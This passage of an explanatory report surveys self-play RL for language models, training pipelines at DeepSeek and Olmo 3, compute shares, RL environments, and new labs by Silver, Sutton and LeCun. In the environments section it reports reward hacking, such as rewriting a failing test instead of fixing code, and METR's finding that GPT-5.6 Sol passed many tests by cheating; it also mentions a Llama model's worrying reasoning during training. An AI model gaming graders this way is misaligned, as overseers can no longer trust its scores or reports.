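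Pu and colleagues then let the filter admit a fixed share of the programs that failed its test (the "leak"), using self-agreement for the solver. Accuracy on the coding task was 0.67 with no leak and 0.65 with a 20% leak, but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak. At 40%, an average over several tests was still about as high as before training, so a developer who watched only that average could have missed the collapse. The gap between self-agreement and accuracy during training was a much earlier warning sign, rising from 0.16 to 0.44 with a leak of only 5%.

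### Running out of new problems

Filtering out bad problems doesn't make the proposer write new problems. Pu and colleagues found that late in training, even with the strict filter, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training pool. They attribute this mainly to a shortage of problems of suitable difficulty. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems until about step 440, and then stopped improving.

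R-Zero lost most of its gains sooner. When Li and colleagues continued training the smaller Qwen model past the third round, its average mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 42.9% by the fifth, almost back to where it had started. The solver had trained for only 75 steps across the five rounds.

Li and colleagues blame repetition. R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch, but the challenger can reword a problem without changing how it is solved. A question about 10 chickens and rabbits with 28 legs has the same solution as one about 10 motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels. The challenger can also repeat a question from an earlier round without penalty. The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to repeat earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%.

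Their remedy, R-Diverse, keeps a memory of earlier questions. A second language model translates each question into a program that would solve it, and the challenger loses reward if the program resembles earlier ones. The solver also practises on some old questions so that it doesn't forget them. With these changes the average rose to 52.6% after five rounds and had not yet started to fall.

Longer runs suggest that this postpones the decline. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six methods, including Absolute Zero, R-Zero and R-Diverse, for 15 rounds. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell in all six. In a detailed study of R-Zero's loop, accuracy on a mathematics test peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and fell to 28.9% by the fifteenth. Pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries, fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model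 had also lost solutions it could previously find.

Wang and colleagues try to detect this in advance by measuring how much new information each round contains. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from the previous round, then compute

C = (average cost of the new round) − (average cost of the previous round),

where the cost of a text is its average negative log probability per token under the small model. If C is close to zero, the small model predicts the new text as easily as the old, which suggests that the round adds little. In R-Zero's loop, C reached zero one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, stopping when C stayed low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule.

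This is a useful warning signal, but it has the same weakness as the curiosity reward, since random text would also be hard to predict. After the loop stops, Wang and colleagues gain a further 2.1 points in mathematics by adding outside problems, chosen because they are new and resemble ones the model gets wrong. The model could therefore still learn after the loop had run out of useful material.

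Simpler self-training shows a similar pattern. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that two Qwen mathematics models gained 3.2 and 5.3 points by the third round, but that further training helped little or made them worse.

### Writing whole environments

A question with one answer gives a model little practice at long tasks, so in *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) a language model writes complete environments as Python programs. Each program tracks a situation, responds to the solver's actions and computes the solver's reward. Some are games, and others simulate software tools that the solver must use to carry out a user's instructions.

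The model also writes a hint for each environment. Its reward is higher if the hint helps the solver, because this suggests that the task is possible but the solver hasn't yet mastered it. In one game, the solver's average reward was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it. The improvement from the hint counts for 40% of the designer's reward, and the other 60% depends on how close the solver's success rate is to the 40–60% range.

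The largest model, with 30 billion weights, improved from 50.2% to 58.3% on average across eight benchmarks after training on its own games, but reached only 53.0% after training on a standard set of environments that people had built. The gains were largest on puzzles generated by programs, at up to 18 points, and were only about 1 point on competition mathematics. They lasted until late in a 400-step run.

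This may be because SPADE doesn't rely only on the model for ideas. The designer reads new passages from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents as it writes. The environments scored 0.68 for diversity with the documents and 0.04 without them, on a scale where 1 means all are completely different. A version that used the documents but did not train the designer scored 0.70, so the variety came from human text rather than the designer's reward. *Dr. Zero* (2026) similarly trains a model to answer questions by searching, without human-written questions or answers, but it relies on an external search environment.

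### How much human input is left

These systems remove only two of the five things people can supply, one in part and the other only at the level of individual problems, though Zhao and colleagues envisage self-improvement "entirely without human intervention" and Huang and colleagues call R-Zero "fully autonomous".

The RL stage needs no human-written worked solutions or answer keys, but pretraining still depends on human examples, and SPADE also uses human documents in the RL stage. People also decide what kind of problems the models write. Absolute Zero's proposer could not pose history problems, because its instructions and interpreter allow only programs.

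People also designed the reward rules, including those that reward the proposer for hard problems and the solver for agreement. SPADE is a partial exception, since the model writes the code that rewards the solver in each environment. But people wrote the rule that rewards the model for writing good environments, so human design has again moved up a level.

In two of Pu and colleagues' successful configurations, the solver's reward contained no information about the right answer. The human contribution was in the filter instead. The Python interpreter determined which problems the solver received, and the solver collapsed without this outside check.

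People also chose the learning algorithms and the criterion for success. The criterion matters a great deal when performance rises and then falls, because someone must decide when to stop. R-Zero looks successful after three rounds and almost useless after five. A developer who uses a benchmark to pick the best round relies on human-written questions and answers. Wang and colleagues' rule avoids this, but they chose its threshold and used such benchmarks to test whether it worked.

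It would be harder to do without people in subjects where answers can't be checked reliably. Yu and colleagues find that self-play research concentrates on subjects with checkable answers. They also tested language models as judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone might mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose the better response 54% of the time, and 75% when it also had a list of criteria. A solver trained against such a judge could learn to write longer or more confident answers instead of better ones.

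*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all describe systems in which a program produces the training signal but people audit the results and decide whether to use them. There are good reasons to keep people in this role. Zhao and colleagues report that their Llama model occasionally produced worrying reasoning during training, which they call an "uh-oh moment". The reward depended only on the answer and its format, so it would not have discouraged this reasoning.

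## How leading developers train and what humans still supply

Leading developers train their models using both prediction and reward. The most detailed accounts of this training come from organisations that publish their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal much less, so outsiders have to infer a good deal about the strongest models from somewhat weaker ones.

### From pretraining to the finished model

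The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation, built Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion or 32 billion weights. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, describe how it trained them. The versions that reason at length went through four main stages:

1. They learned to predict text, first from a very large general collection and then from selected data and long documents.
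2. They learned to reproduce worked solutions.
3. They saw pairs of answers and learned to make the better one more probable.
4. They learned by RL from verifiable rewards.

Other models generated much of the material for the later stages, which took about 4.9 million processor-hours on a supercomputer. The developers discarded RL questions that the model already got right too often, because these would have taught it little. RL raised the models' scores above their third-stage results by 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning tests.

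DeepSeek uses reward at one remove. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it describes training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming. Each specialist learns from examples and then by RL, with rewards suited to its area. More than ten specialists then teach a single final model. This model writes its own answers, and at each token it moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist by reducing

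Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the final model's probability for a token, q is the specialist's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, to which the final model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the specialist gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The update to the logits is then about (−0.46, 0.12, 0.34). With the same starting probabilities and a reward for the third answer, the average update was only (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09), and nine tries in ten produced no update at all. A specialist therefore provides a much fuller signal than a reward does, but somebody has to train the specialist first.

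DeepSeek finished training its previous model with a stage of RL on a mixture of tasks, but for V4 it replaced that stage entirely with this kind of teaching. The final model therefore gets much of its skill from reward indirectly, as Gato did, which makes it hard to sort leading models into reward-trained and prediction-trained.

Many tasks have no automatic check, so developers have usually handled them with RL from human feedback, in which people rate or compare many answers. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and the language model trains on those predictions. For V4, DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model and had the language model itself grade answers against written rubrics. RL trains the model both to write answers and to grade them. DeepSeek reports that this works better and needs only a small set of human annotations. It also calls the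 resulting scores highly robust, but that claim is harder to accept without independent tests, because GPT-5.1 often misjudged answers in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

Designers also decide how long V4 should think. The model has three levels of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek used a different length penalty for each during RL.

### How much computing power goes to reward

In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on the new kind of RL was still "small for all players", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. DeepSeek's figures from that period fit his description. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts post-training, meaning everything after the prediction stages, at 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million processor-hours. That figure presumably excludes the processor-hours used to train the R1 models whose reasoning V3 learned to copy.

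The share has grown since then, although few developers disclose it. Morrison and colleagues' figures for Olmo 3 are unusually complete because they include experiments and failed runs. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the vendor Digital Applied, reports a much larger share at Cursor, a maker of programming software. Cursor reportedly disclosed spending more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the underlying model.

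| Model | What the figure compares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training, out of the final training run | 0.2% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion weights | Preference pairs and RL, out of the final training run | 8% |
| Olmo 3, all versions | RL, out of final runs and experiments | 17% |
| Composer 1.5 | RL, out of RL and pretraining combined | Over 50% |

The rows measure different things, and the last one is second-hand and concerns a model built for programming. They still show that RL is no longer always a small final step in training.

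However, RL can use a large share of the training compute without producing a large share of the model's ability. It may take a larger share partly because it needs a lot of compute to learn. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, 87% of the energy used in the last two stages went into generating attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each. The processors that updated the weights spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for these attempts.

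Developers may also have turned to RL because pretraining had become harder to scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that OpenAI scaled up pretraining about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, with little progress in scaling it since. If so, RL grew because it was the easiest way to get the next improvement, and its growth doesn't show that it contributed most to the finished model.

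*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses small models to study how to divide a fixed training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). More pretraining worked better when the budget was low, and the best share for RL rose as the budget grew. But in the smallest family of models, with 20 million weights, the highest score RL could eventually reach also tended to rise with more pretraining.

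### Why rising scores do not identify the cause

Kourabi and Patel (2026), who analyse the AI industry for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, credit major recent gains to increased RL compute, but note that developers also keep improving pretraining. They may be right about the gains, but comparing the scores of successive models can't establish this, because developers change several things at once.

DeepSeek's last two models illustrate the problem. Between V3.2 and V4, the company trained new base models, replaced the final RL stage, and expanded the context window to a million tokens. During tool use, V4 also keeps its earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, whereas V3.2 discarded it. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much this kind of change can matter even when the weights stay the same.

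Base models have also become strong enough to account for many high scores by themselves. DeepSeek's V4 report compares three base models before the RL it describes. They scored 90% to 93% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 57% to 65% on the harder MATH problems. DeepSeek's account of V3.2 gives both pretraining and RL a role. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company says a larger computational budget gave the model reasoning scores comparable to GPT-5's. It says the model has narrower knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it received less total training, and it plans to fix this with more pretraining.

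Even complete disclosure would not always show how much of a gain came from the base model and how much from RL. Suppose an old base model scores 20% before RL and 40% after, while a new one scores 40% before and 80% after the same RL. The total gain, from the old base model without RL to the new one with it, is 60 points. RL adds 20 points to the old model and 40 to the new one, so its share of the gain is either a third or two-thirds, depending on which change one counts first. Each change alone would add 20 points, and the remaining 20 come from combining them.

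A rise in score between two versions of a model can be credited to post-training only if both versions had the same pretraining and the testers used the same software. Some commentators overlook this, including Digital Applied, which credits post-training with a 6.8-point rise between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on a test of fixing software bugs. The before-and-after comparison for Olmo 3 is more informative because the starting model is the same, but it shows only what RL added to that model.

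### Who writes the tasks and the tests

To train a model with RL on office work, developers need an environment, which consists of tasks, the software to do them in, and a grader. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, a post by Barber and Denain for the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on interviews with 18 people at companies that build environments or train models. The first environments were for mathematics and programming, but a major area of growth is now business work, such as filing reports, editing spreadsheets and using the customer database Salesforce.

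This has created a large market for human work. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments the following year. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on RL. The interviewees found it hard to manage a growing number of task builders without losing quality. Programs write some of the tasks, and DeepSeek credits a large task-generating system with much of V3.2's skill at using tools. But people still have to decide which kinds of work to include and what counts as a good result.

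Leading developers also work hard to get the reward right. For Olmo 3, between 91% and 93% of all RL compute went into development, including trial and error with reward designs, ways of generating attempts, and training settings. Programs like Eureka automate part of this search for simulated robots, but the Olmo team had to do much of it by experiment.

Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking as a top concern. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score from the grader without doing what the grader's designer wanted, for example by rewriting a failing test instead of fixing the program. Builders have to revise an environment many times to prevent this.

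The evaluation organisation METR met the same problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours under the strictest way of counting cheating and over 270 hours under the most lenient. The estimate for the same model on the same tasks thus depended heavily on what the evaluators accepted as success.

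METR did not regard these figures as robust, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the higher figure can't be used to judge Sol's ability. The gap between them still shows that Sol passed a significant number of tests in ways their designers might reject. If a developer had used the same tests as a reward, training would have reinforced the cheating. METR specialises in writing such tests, so the cheating suggests that specifying success remains hard even when a program can check the result.

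### How much of the research the models do

People choose the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Two companies have tried to measure how much of this work their models now do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and none of Anthropic's research was fully autonomous.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said that people still set its research priorities. According to the news site Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed human intervention.

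Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. A model that overestimates its contribution to a project might well make the same mistake when rating it. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss for this reason, but the exact figures deserve some caution until outsiders can repeat the measurement.

The two measures also concern labour more than control, so neither company's figure shows how far machines have taken over the choice of rewards. A researcher who spends an hour choosing the goal of a two-week project and another hour judging the result has done very little of the work but has supplied the criterion for success. An index of this kind could therefore approach 100% while people still chose every reward. It could also stay low in a company that let its models choose rewards for their successors.

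### Companies built on each view

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The survey had no question about whether reward was the missing ingredient, or whether a system could do without a human-designed one. It is also unclear what respondents counted as "current approaches". Large-scale RL on language models was new at the time, so many of them may have been thinking mainly of pretraining.

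Three well-known critics of current methods started companies around this time, and each represents a different position on reward and prediction.

**Ineffable Intelligence**, David Silver's London company, has committed most fully to learning from reward. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders"*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describes a plan to build an agent that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining, imitation or human data. Huang and Lin hope the agent will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go further.

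This would completely remove human examples, which every leading language model still learns from. But Huang and Lin also write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", so somebody has to build that world. Kahn says the person training the model sets the reward in RL. People would then still design the environment and the reward, and building the environment could be an enormous job if it has to teach language and physics.

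Huang and Lin's main precedent is AlphaGo Zero. They write that removing human games from training raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But part of that gain came from other changes, such as DeepMind's redesign of the network. Science as a whole also has no equivalent of Go's fast simulator and exact score.

Ineffable has published no results. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations from Ineffable, and its median forecast for the first public result was February 2028. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, noted that Ineffable had no product.

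**Oak Lab.** Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced this company in July 2026, when they left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company. They also rely on RL, but they think today's learning algorithms are inadequate for it. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton as calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas.

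Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate and has to change as its circumstances do, so they want agents to learn continuously while acting. On Sequoia Capital's podcast they call synthetic data "a big mistake", which sets them apart from developers who train on large amounts of it, and to some extent from Silver, if his agent is to learn in an artificial world. Sutton still estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

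BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts. By comparison, each processor that generated attempts for Olmo 3's reasoning model drew about 600 watts. According to The Decoder, the agents are also supposed to handle variation, evaluation and selection themselves. This would move more of the learning process into the machine, but an RL agent would still need some reward to evaluate its behaviour. Oak Lab was in its earliest stages in July and has no known published results. Sutton's earlier experiments on networks that stop learning support the company's diagnosis, but they do not show that its proposed design works.

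**AMI Labs**, the Paris company Yann LeCun launched in January 2026, relies mainly on prediction. It raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* says the company is developing world models trained on real-world data, for uses such as drones and robotaxis, and plans to publish research.

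In slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun asks why AI agents need enormous numbers of examples to imitate, or massive simulation, and still cannot learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He wants systems that can solve a new problem the first time they encounter it, by searching for a solution. An agent with a good enough world model could do this by trying out actions in the model instead of collecting rewards for them in the world.

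LeCun has co-written relevant papers since AMI Labs began, but it is unclear how much of the work was done there. One describes LeWorldModel, a small network with about 15 million weights that learns to predict from raw video pixels. French Tech Journal reports that it plans 48 times faster than alternatives based on much larger networks, and names collaborators at the Canadian institute Mila and at Meta. In another, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) present *AdaJEPA*, a world model that keeps adapting while the agent acts. V-JEPA 2's weights stayed fixed while its robot worked, so its predictions could not improve when the surroundings differed from its training data. *AdaJEPA* is meant to fix this using only the observed results of actions.

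Neither paper demonstrates general AI, and AMI Labs has not published a result showing that its full design works. *The Billion-Dollar Bet on 'World Models'* reports that the company has said it will devote its first year entirely to fundamental research, so the lack of a product in 2026 is not much evidence against its approach.
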